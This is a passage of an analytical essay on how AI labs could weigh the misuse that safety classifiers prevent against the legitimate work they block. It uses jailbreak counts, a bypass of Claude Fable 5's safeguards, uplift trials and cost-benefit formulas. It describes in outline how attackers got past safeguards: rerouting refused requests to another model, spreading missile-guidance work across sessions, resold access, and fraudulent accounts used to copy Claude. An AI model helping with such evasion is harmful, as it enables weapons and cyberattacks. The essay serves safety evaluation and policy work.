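An outside count is consistent with this. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that the number of previously known jailbreaks that still worked fell across successive Claude models, from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall's company, 0DIN, runs a bug bounty for AI models and had only a few days with Fable before the suspension, so 11 is a minimum. The counts also don't account for severity, and one jailbreak that produces working ransomware would matter more than eleven that produce mildly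 rude text.

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards and still produce a poor answer. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested this on harmless questions, because nobody can safely check bomb instructions for accuracy. The researchers trained models to refuse questions with known answers, in subjects such as math and biology, and then used eight jailbreaks to make the models answer anyway. All eight got past the refusals on math, but the answers were consistently worse than the models' normal ones. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%.

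An attacker whose jailbreak succeeds may therefore get a useless answer, perhaps without realizing it. If so, a safeguard prevents somewhat more harm than its recall implies. But the 92% is the worst result, and an attacker who can check the output, for example by running the code, can keep trying until something works.

Labs also search their own records for successful attacks. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that, after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content out of the model. That is mildly reassuring, but such a review could miss the most successful jailbreaks, because they would also evade the lab's monitoring.

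### The June 2026 bypass

These results all concern whether a safeguard can stop a request. The episode that took Fable 5 offline shows that this may be a poor measure of how much harm the safeguard prevents.

After Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards, the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 as well as Fable, and Anthropic suspended both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the government let Mythos 5 return on June 26 to US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day.

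Meanwhile, Anthropic had given the tasks from Amazon's report to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code demonstrating one exploit, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. An attacker whom Fable refused could have got this particular help from any of several public models within minutes.

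By Anthropic's account, the new classifier prevents almost no harm, even though it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic didn't say how many more false positives it causes in routine coding, but even a small increase would be hard to justify when it prevents so little misuse.

The suspension was a much bigger burden on users than the classifier. At launch, the classifiers diverted roughly 5% of sessions. At that rate, assuming steady traffic, they would take more than a year to affect as many sessions as the suspension, which took Fable away from everyone for 19 days. So the new classifier's main benefit may have been helping to end the suspension rather than preventing cyberattacks. That was still a good reason for Anthropic to build it, and most users were probably better off as a result.

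The bypass may not have been as harmless as the comparison suggests. Anthropic, which badly wanted its model back, ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers reported. If the same technique would have worked on much harder targets, matching Fable on the easy ones proves little. The government testers praised Fable's safeguards as a whole, but that doesn't establish what this one technique could have unlocked.

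### A scale for severity

The government had no agreed way to judge how serious Amazon's finding was. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes.

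| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
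| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public |

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, even if it is public and works every time. The Amazon bypass would presumably score at or near zero if Anthropic's tests are right.

Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

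The benefit of a safeguard shrinks as other tools improve, even if the safeguard works as well as ever. A lab that scored a jailbreak in June should therefore score it again in December.

This also makes the rule awkward to apply in advance. Anthropic says it wants Fable to find vulnerabilities that many other models can find and to withhold those that only top experts could find. But a classifier usually has to judge a request before anyone knows what the model will find. Two people may use the same words to ask Fable to check a program for flaws, and it may find a well-known error for one and a severe, previously unknown flaw for the other.

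Under the draft scale, Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's calculated severity level if it thinks the formula understates the danger, for instance because a fix will take a long time, but it can never lower the level. None of the scale's axes measures how a fix would affect legitimate users, so the scale can help a lab decide how fast to respond to a jailbreak but not how many false positives it should accept from the fix.

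### Trials of uplift

Blocking an answer prevents harm only if the answer would have helped a malicious user cause it. The usual term for that help is uplift, meaning what the user gains from the model beyond what they could get elsewhere.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave each 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

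Half the participants could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers. The difference between the groups' results is therefore a rough estimate of how much help a perfect classifier could have removed.

The two groups hardly differed on the main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

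The partial results look better for the AI. Of the people who had it, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and they did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI made success less likely) to 2.62. A classifier that blocked all of this help would cut novices' successes by about 30% if the true figure is 1.4, and by about 60% if it is 2.62.

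The participants' records suggest why the AI didn't help more. It often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and they didn't know enough to notice. Participants who used the AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

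The trial's result doesn't really show that Fable 5's biology block was pointless. The best models in the trial were about a year older than Fable 5, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for frontier AI. Anthropic doesn't dispute the result for models of that period. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models, including one used in the trial, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, but that the company can no longer give that assurance for current models.

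Attackers also include experts, who can recognize a wrong DNA sequence and ask again, so a model that is right most of the time may help them far more than it helps beginners. The large speedup that Anthropic reported for biologists using Mythos 5 is consistent with this, but its exercise had no comparison group without the model, so it is weaker evidence about uplift than Hong's trial, which tested older models with novices. Repeating that trial with trained biologists and a 2026 model would be expensive, but labs would learn much more about how much misuse their biology classifiers prevent.

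In cybersecurity, attackers don't need laboratory skills, and a model can carry out much of the attack itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a newer test as a check. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that one too.

Real attacks give less tidy but more direct evidence. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude in a series of break-ins. In one case they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of raiding a software provider's customers. Anthropic thinks that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. That is a judgment, because it can't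 rerun the attacks without AI, but the criminals very likely gained something from using Claude.

They did all this with models that had safeguards, so some of the evidence for uplift is also evidence that safeguards often fail to prevent it.

### Open models and resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The warning appeared in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about attacks run by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to free hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

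Someone who runs an open model on their own computer faces no classifier, monitoring or ban. Someone who buys access to Claude from a reseller still has to get past Claude's classifiers, but identity checks and bans fall on the reseller, who can open new accounts. Stricter rules for individual users won't do much to stop misuse by either route.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A safeguard that keeps a frontier model from discovering unknown flaws doesn't stop an attacker who gets in through a forgotten password. A rise in known flaws also doesn't automatically lead to more attacks. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that at the start of November, when software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities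 at a time, experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

How much an attacker loses by switching to an open model depends on how good that model is. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open models with earlier closed ones. On short tasks testing particular skills, the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks against a company network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

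The substitutes are also cheap. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Refusals hardly slowed AISI down. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks in a separate evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

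But an attacker who has to settle for GLM-5.2 loses some capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, the safeguards on a frontier model mainly delay misuse. Attackers could download a model as capable as June's Fable 5 sometime between October 2026 and January 2027. The delay is still valuable because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix flaws first. A safeguard that slows defenders down therefore wastes part of that time. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the big jumps that closed ones made in April, so the delay could be longer.

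Closed models may be helping open models catch up sooner. Anthropic says that Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, and trained its own Qwen models on Claude's reasoning. Such training can pass on Claude's capabilities but not its safeguards. A classifier that stops this copying might therefore do more to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers than one that blocks individual attack requests.

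No lab has published the share of blocked attackers who find equally good help elsewhere. A lab could partly estimate this share by giving the best open model a random sample of the clearly harmful requests it has blocked, then asking experts whether the answers would help an attacker as much as the lab's own model would have. This would show how many attackers would get worse help by switching, though not how many actually switch.

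### Cases that Anthropic investigated

Anthropic's September report includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds their names and countries.

The best-documented case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily. The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, so by the usual measure it performed perfectly.

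Anthropic's investigators then found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had noticed that refusals annoyed these customers and had routed the requests to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version of the rerouting system, which the developer had described to it as a fix for over-refusal. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

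In this case the safeguard blocked the harmful requests, but the customers didn't give up, and they could use another model. Whether the block prevented any harm depends on how much worse that model's answers were, which Anthropic doesn't report.

A more encouraging case involves a bird flu researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting the virus to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models had classifiers that blocked such work, so all of it took place on two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two gave mostly clerical help, much less than a more capable model would have given. The safeguards seem to have reduced the uplift without stopping the research. But this is Anthropic's estimate of its own safeguards, and the researcher may also have used other companies' models.

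In the other three cases, the classifiers let most of the work through. In about an hour, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application about the virus family that includes smallpox. Two researchers worked on toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic says the classifiers behaved as intended in the toxin cases, because it had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. It concluded that in areas like this a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that only vetted users should get the most advanced biological capabilities.

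The cases show that some scientists linked to states of concern want American models badly enough to evade the controls, but not that anyone was building a weapon or that stricter blocking would have prevented one. They also aren't typical. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Cases like these also overrepresent persistent attackers, because someone who gives up after one refusal leaves little to investigate and is less likely to end up in a report than someone who comes back with new accounts. The safeguards may therefore discourage amateurs much more often than the cases suggest.

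A ban can come too late to prevent misuse. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose by spreading the work over many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation software that it could keep using without Claude.

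Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, the period that the report covers, apart from one case of copying the model's abilities. The strict safeguards may have prevented misuse, but as with the security claims that Herley criticized, the absence of known attacks is also consistent with the safeguards being unnecessary. Fable was available to the public for only about 65 days, less than a quarter of the period. Attackers may also have stayed with Opus and Sonnet because those were good enough, or have misused Fable in ways that Anthropic didn't detect.

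## How to weigh both sides in one calculation

To weigh prevented cyberattacks against blocked homework questions in one calculation, a lab has to measure both in the same unit, such as dollars. Dollars are a crude measure of a life or a delayed medicine, but a lab that doesn't choose a unit still makes the trade, without writing the numbers down, whenever it sets a classifier's threshold.

The benefit of a safeguard over some period is:

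harmful requests × recall × share of attackers who can't get the help elsewhere × expected harm per request

The expected harm of a request is the damage an answer could lead to, multiplied by the chance that it would. That chance is small even for a malicious request, because many would-be attackers fail at a later step.

The cost is:

benign requests × false positive rate × loss per block + costs that everyone pays

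The last term covers added delay and computing power.

Two of these terms are simplifications. A blocked attacker can try again, so the share of attacks a safeguard stops is usually lower than the share of harmful requests it blocks. An attacker who switches to a weaker model still gets some help, so the third term in the benefit should be the average share of the harm avoided when this model doesn't answer.

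### An invented example

Suppose people send a model 100 million requests, 100 of them harmful. A classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, and each wrongful block costs a user $1. These figures are invented. The classifier then wrongly blocks about 500,000 requests, which costs users about $500,000.

With a recall of 95%, the classifier blocks 95 of the 100 harmful requests. If only 10% of attackers have no good alternative, blocking prevents the misuse behind 9.5 of those requests. The safeguard then breaks even if the expected harm from each of those 9.5 is about $52,600 ($500,000 / 9.5).

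Few requests for help with an ordinary scam would carry that much expected harm. But suppose a harmful answer could contribute to a $10 billion disaster. The safeguard is then worth having if more than about 1 in 190,000 such answers leads to the disaster. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $100,000 per answer. At 1 in a million, it is only $10,000, and the safeguard costs more than it saves.

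The result depends much more on some assumptions than on others.

| Assumption changed | Expected harm per stopped request needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | $52,600 |
| Recall is 100% instead of 95% | $50,000 |
| False positive rate is 0.05% instead of 0.5% | $5,300 |
| 50% of attackers lack an alternative, instead of 10% | $10,500 |
| 1% of attackers lack an alternative | $526,000 |
| Each wrongful block costs $11, because a few delay important work | $579,000 |
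| 10,000 of the requests are harmful, instead of 100 | $526 |

Perfect recall would barely change the answer here, but the answer can change tenfold depending on what share of attackers have no alternative. No lab has published that share.

The example leaves out computing costs and delays that affect every request. If answering a request costs one cent in computing, a classifier that raises that by 1%, like Anthropic's two-stage system, adds $10,000 to the total. One that raises it by 23.7%, like the company's earlier classifiers, adds $237,000, almost half the cost of all the wrongful blocks. A delay of a tenth of a second on every request adds up to about 2,800 hours, or $40,000 at the hourly rate Herley used.

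Wang and colleagues score filters separately on security, overhead and false positives. Separate scores are enough to choose between two filters if one is better on every measure. If one is faster and the other makes fewer mistakes, the lab has to decide how much delay it will accept to avoid a mistake.

### The rule for a single request

The rule given earlier was to block when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, where p is the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering it and C the loss from blocking it wrongly. That version treats a blocked attacker as unable to get help anywhere else. With B, the expected harm that a block actually prevents, in place of H, the rule is to block when

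p / (1 − p) > C / B

The left side is the odds that the request is harmful. If only 10% of attackers lack an alternative, B is a tenth of H, and blocking makes sense only when those odds are about ten times as high as they would need to be if B equaled H.

In the example, the odds that a random request is harmful are about 1 to a million. A flag from the classifier multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate (0.95 / 0.005 = 190), which raises them to about 1 to 5,300. If the expected harm per harmful request is $100,000, B is $10,000 and the lab should block any request with odds above 1 to 10,000, including flagged requests. If the expected harm is $10,000, the threshold rises to 1 to 1,000, and the lab should answer flagged requests.

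The multiplier can be far below 190. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 "red-team" tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task was a request for peptides that would bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One red-team task was a request for help producing a protein that could be identified as toxic only from the attached sequence file. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks.

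On that set of tasks the multiplier is below 1, so a refusal makes it less likely that the request was harmful. A lab following the rule would have more reason to block the tasks that got through than the ones that were refused. The filters probably do better on real traffic, because the testers deliberately put alarming words in the routine tasks and kept them out of the red-team tasks, whereas a careless attacker wouldn't avoid them.

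### Where to put the threshold

A safeguard can pass the test as a whole even if its lowest-scoring blocks would fail on their own. Suppose the lab in the example raises the score at which its classifier blocks, so that the false positive rate falls to 0.1% and recall to 87%. Wrongful blocks now cost $100,000, and the classifier truly stops 8.7 harmful requests. The original setting costs users $400,000 more and stops only 0.8 more harmful requests, which works out to $500,000 for each additional request stopped.

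If each stopped request carries $100,000 of expected harm, the wide setting has a net benefit of $450,000 over having no safeguard, and the narrow setting has a net benefit of $770,000. A lab that compared its wide setting only with having no safeguard would keep it, even though the narrow setting is better.

A lab also needs to distinguish a better classifier from a stricter one. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with two measures from signal detection theory. Both measures convert each rate into z, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations. The separation, d′, is z(recall) − z(false positive rate), and a higher value means the system distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better. The threshold, c, is −½ × [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)], and a lower value means the system refuses more readily. The two settings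 in the example both have a d′ of 4.2, so they could be the same classifier with different thresholds.

The same calculation applies to SecureBio's biology test, in which OpenAI's Astra had both a higher recall and a higher false positive rate than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's d′ was about 2.7 and Astra's about 2.6, so there is no evidence here that the newer system was better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Its whole gain in recall could have come from a stricter threshold. The difference in d′ is too small to mean much, and the calculation assumes that scores for harmful and benign requests follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

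### When nobody knows the probability

The decision in the example depends on whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and nobody can measure which is correct.

The case for precaution is that the two possible mistakes differ in size. Suppose the pessimists among experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the optimists put it at 1 in 10 million. If the lab blocks and the optimists are right, it wastes about $490,000. If it doesn't block and the pessimists are right, the expected loss is $9 million more than blocking would have cost. The lab should block if it gives the pessimists a little more than a 5% chance of being right.

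One objection is that a large enough imagined harm can justify any block. If someone assumes a $10 trillion disaster instead of a $10 billion one, the expected harm rises a thousandfold without any new evidence. Even the optimists' estimate then gives an expected harm of $1 million per request, and the safeguard passes easily.

This objection is a serious problem for anyone who multiplies a tiny guessed probability by an enormous guessed harm. But the rule uses the harm that a block prevents, which can be zero however bad the disaster is. For example, Fable 5's classifiers blocked an exam question about giraffes, and blocking it did not make a pandemic any less likely. A lab that wants to justify a block by pointing to a catastrophe should have to explain how that kind of answer would help cause it, and then test whether people with the answer get further than people without it.

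The calculation should also include the small chance that a wrongful block leads to an enormous loss. A block could conceivably hold up a vaccine or a security patch that would have prevented a disaster as large as one a harmful answer could cause. In the example, there are about 52,600 wrongful blocks for each harmful request truly stopped. The risk of disaster therefore favors blocking only if a harmful answer is more than about 52,600 times as likely to cause one as a wrongful block is to let one happen. That seems quite plausible for a request to design a pathogen, but doubtful for a request to find a bug in a web server.

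A lab can avoid putting a price on disaster by capping the risk it will accept. It might decide, for instance, that its model may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and then choose the safeguard that burdens users least while keeping the risk within that cap. Engineers use similar limits for dams and nuclear plants.

A cap on risk keeps ever larger imagined harms from justifying ever more blocking, because the lab has no reason to block more once the risk is below the cap. But the lab still has to estimate the probability it hoped to avoid estimating, and it has to choose the cap, which may be far too strict or too loose if it's set without regard to users. A cap also treats a risk slightly above the limit as intolerable and ignores one slightly below it. A lab could reasonably use a cap for catastrophes and ordinary cost-benefit analysis for fraud and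 other common misuse, where it can count actual victims.

### One layer at a time

A single total for a stack of safeguards can hide a layer that heavily burdens legitimate users and does nothing useful. To judge one layer, a lab should compare the full stack with the same stack minus that layer, then apply the formula to the difference.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) provides the numbers for such a comparison. The study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, first separately and then together. In the main attack, a program placed various sentences in front of 100 harmful requests and kept refining the combinations that worked best. The program ran three times, for a total of 300 attempts against each safeguard. In a second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own requests, with about a thirtieth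 as many tries.

The test for false refusals used 100 benign prompts, written as harmless counterparts to the harmful ones, and 400 prompts from OR-Bench. Any benign prompt that didn't get an answer counted as a false refusal, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused.

| Safeguard | Main attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Matched benign prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
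|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Defensive prompt (instructions that prime the model to refuse) | 75% | 7% | 39% | 86% |
| Guard model (a separate classifier) | 3% | 19% | 26% | 35% |
| Probe on the model's middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% | 25% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% | 17% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the request | 65% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
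| Filter for odd characters and fragments | 74% | 24% | 8% | 16% |

The defensive prompt did nothing to stop the main attack, but it raised the model's refusal rate on the matched benign prompts from 8% to 39%. Based on that attack alone, the lab should delete the prompt.

The second attack makes the decision harder. The prompt cut its success rate from 22% to 7%, but the guard model, which had almost stopped the main attack, hardly helped against this one. A layer's recall therefore depends on which attacks real criminals use, and a lab that tested only one kind of attack would have misjudged both layers.

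Adding up the layers' separate refusals of benign prompts also gives the wrong total for the whole stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each layer separately on 100 matched benign prompts, 60 were refused by at least one layer. The whole stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. Some layers change the request or the model's instructions, so layers can together cause refusals that none would cause alone. On OR-Bench, the whole stack refused 398 of 400 prompts.

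In the assembled results, removing the guard model from the stack raises the main attack's success rate from 2% to 57% and lowers refusals of matched benign prompts only from 83% to 82%. Keeping the guard model and removing the other six layers raises the attack's success rate from 2% to 3%, a difference of two attempts in 300, and lowers those refusals from 83% to 26%. The other six layers account for most of the extra refusals and almost none of the protection against this attack, though they might protect more against the second attack.

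A frontier lab's system would give different numbers, since Vicuna is a weak model and the benign prompts were hard cases. But the gap between layers can be just as large in commercial systems. Wintermute and colleagues found that with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine biology tasks, while the model itself refused 4%. The blocked tasks never reached the model, so it would refuse more than 4% without the filter. Still, fixing the filter would help those biologists much more than retraining the model.

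### What a lab could measure

Labs could replace many of the invented figures with measurements. Each measurement method has limits, some to protect users' privacy and others to avoid helping attackers.

| Method | What the lab learns | Privacy limit | Safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a classifier without blocking | How many requests a new rule would flag | Checking the flags means storing people's messages | Harmful requests get answers unless the old safeguards stay on |
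| Auditing random samples of blocked traffic | The share of blocks that were mistakes | Strangers read private conversations | Reviewers see dangerous material, and cover stories can fool them |
| Appeals | Which blocks users care enough to contest | Users have to explain their work, perhaps with documents | Attackers find out which explanations succeed |
| Randomized thresholds | How a slightly stricter setting affects users | People may not know they are in an experiment | Some accounts get weaker protection |
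| Task completion | How much work the safeguards stop or spoil | The lab has to follow a person's task from start to finish | Comparison runs without safeguards have to stay inside the lab |
| Results by field | Which professions bear most of the burden | In a small field, a few statistics may identify someone | Published rates can reveal the least guarded subjects |

Running a classifier without blocking, often called shadow mode, is already common practice. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that manages a company's use of several AI vendors. Its administrators test new limits on real traffic and don't enforce them until they understand the effect. Cunningham and colleagues obtained Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate in a month-long shadow trial. Such a trial can catch a bad rule before it annoys users. But since nobody gets blocked, the lab can't observe whether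 users would have reworded their requests or left, and attackers have nothing to adapt to.

A flag count also doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones, so a lab needs audits. In the invented example, 1 in about 5,300 blocked requests is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Reviewers could establish that nearly all the blocks were mistakes but would learn almost nothing about recall. The five harmful requests that the classifier missed are among more than 99 million others. The lab could look for them by sampling heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold and then adjusting for the uneven sampling. It would still miss an attack disguised well enough to score near zero.

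Appeals are cheaper, and users can supply context that the classifier lacked. A lab can't calculate a false positive rate from them, though, because most people won't appeal, and those who got a vague answer may not realize there was anything to appeal. Appeals are probably most useful for finding subjects where the classifier keeps making the same mistake.

Randomized thresholds would give the best evidence of how much blocks hinder legitimate users. The lab would randomly assign accounts to a slightly stricter or looser setting and compare how many people finish their tasks. If 10% abandon their tasks under one setting and 12% under the other, just under 4,000 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The lab should randomize accounts instead of individual requests, because otherwise anyone could resend a request until it reached the looser setting. An attacker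 with several accounts could still look for a lenient one, so the experiment should cover only requests in the benign part of the safety margin. Even a very large experiment couldn't measure the effect on catastrophes, because they are far too rare.

Measuring task completion can capture losses that a count of blocked requests misses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate for tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted was only slightly above the 15.8% that Opus 4.8 scored as the main model. Without a fallback, the loss can be nearly total. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable named the right rare disease first in 0.36% of cases on a diagnosis test. The safeguards had blocked nearly every question. Three weaker models, which refused none, scored 20.9% to 27.7%. These results date from July, before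 Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier.

Results by field are probably the most neglected of these measurements. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU but 26.05% of those from the graduate-level GPQA. Larger classifiers generally did better, so some of the gap came from a lack of expertise, which a lab could fix by paying for a larger classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem with their middle-layer probe. They set its threshold to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the matched benign prompts.

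### Published safety cases

AI developers can already use a safety case to argue that their safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous equipment.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The main claim is that the assistant adds no more than some amount T of expected large-scale harm. To support it, the developer pays a red team (testers who play the attacker) to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long the testers take to get each one. The testers should be more skilled on average than the attackers the developer is worried about, who are novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

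An "uplift model" turns the testers' times into an estimate of harm. The yearly risk is

a × D × average chance of success

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success grows with the time an attacker spends, so the average depends on how long different attackers are willing to keep going. Safeguards add to the time needed. If an attacker could finish a step in 30 days with an unguarded model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, the step takes 90 days, and many people will give up first. This is better than using recall per request, because it allows for attackers who try again.

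Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model, 0.5% with an unguarded model and 0.2% with a guarded one, so the expected yearly damage is $100 million, $500 million and $200 million. The safety case compares T with the $100 million that the guarded model adds. The benefit in the cost-benefit formula is the $300 million that the safeguards remove. A developer can get both numbers from the same risk model, but a safety case needs only the first.

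Clymer and colleagues also plan for safeguards that stop working. In one simulation, the risk exceeds T three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that promises to respond within one month has time to fix the problem. In an extreme case, the developer would restrict access to the assistant.

The model omits what benign users lose from the safeguards and from restricted access. Clymer and colleagues mention that the benefits of deployment change over time and warn that overly cautious evaluations could burden AI companies unnecessarily, but they include neither point in the calculation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes misuse safety cases as demonstrating that the risk is "tolerably low". That standard covers the remaining risk but not how much useful work the developer blocked to reduce it.

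A developer could therefore write an excellent safety case for a useless product. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed put the same seven safeguards around Llama 2, which refuses far more readily than Vicuna. None of the 300 attacks succeeded, but the system also refused all 500 benign prompts.

The omission is understandable, because a safety case is meant to show that a system is safe, and a regulator may not care whether it is also pleasant to use. But a developer could easily add a claim that no available setting would keep the risk below T with less burden on benign users, and support it with the measurements above. The Llama 2 stack would probably fail that test, because the guard model alone kept successful attacks to about 1% and refused fewer of the matched benign prompts. The other six layers would be justified only if T were too strict to allow that 1%.
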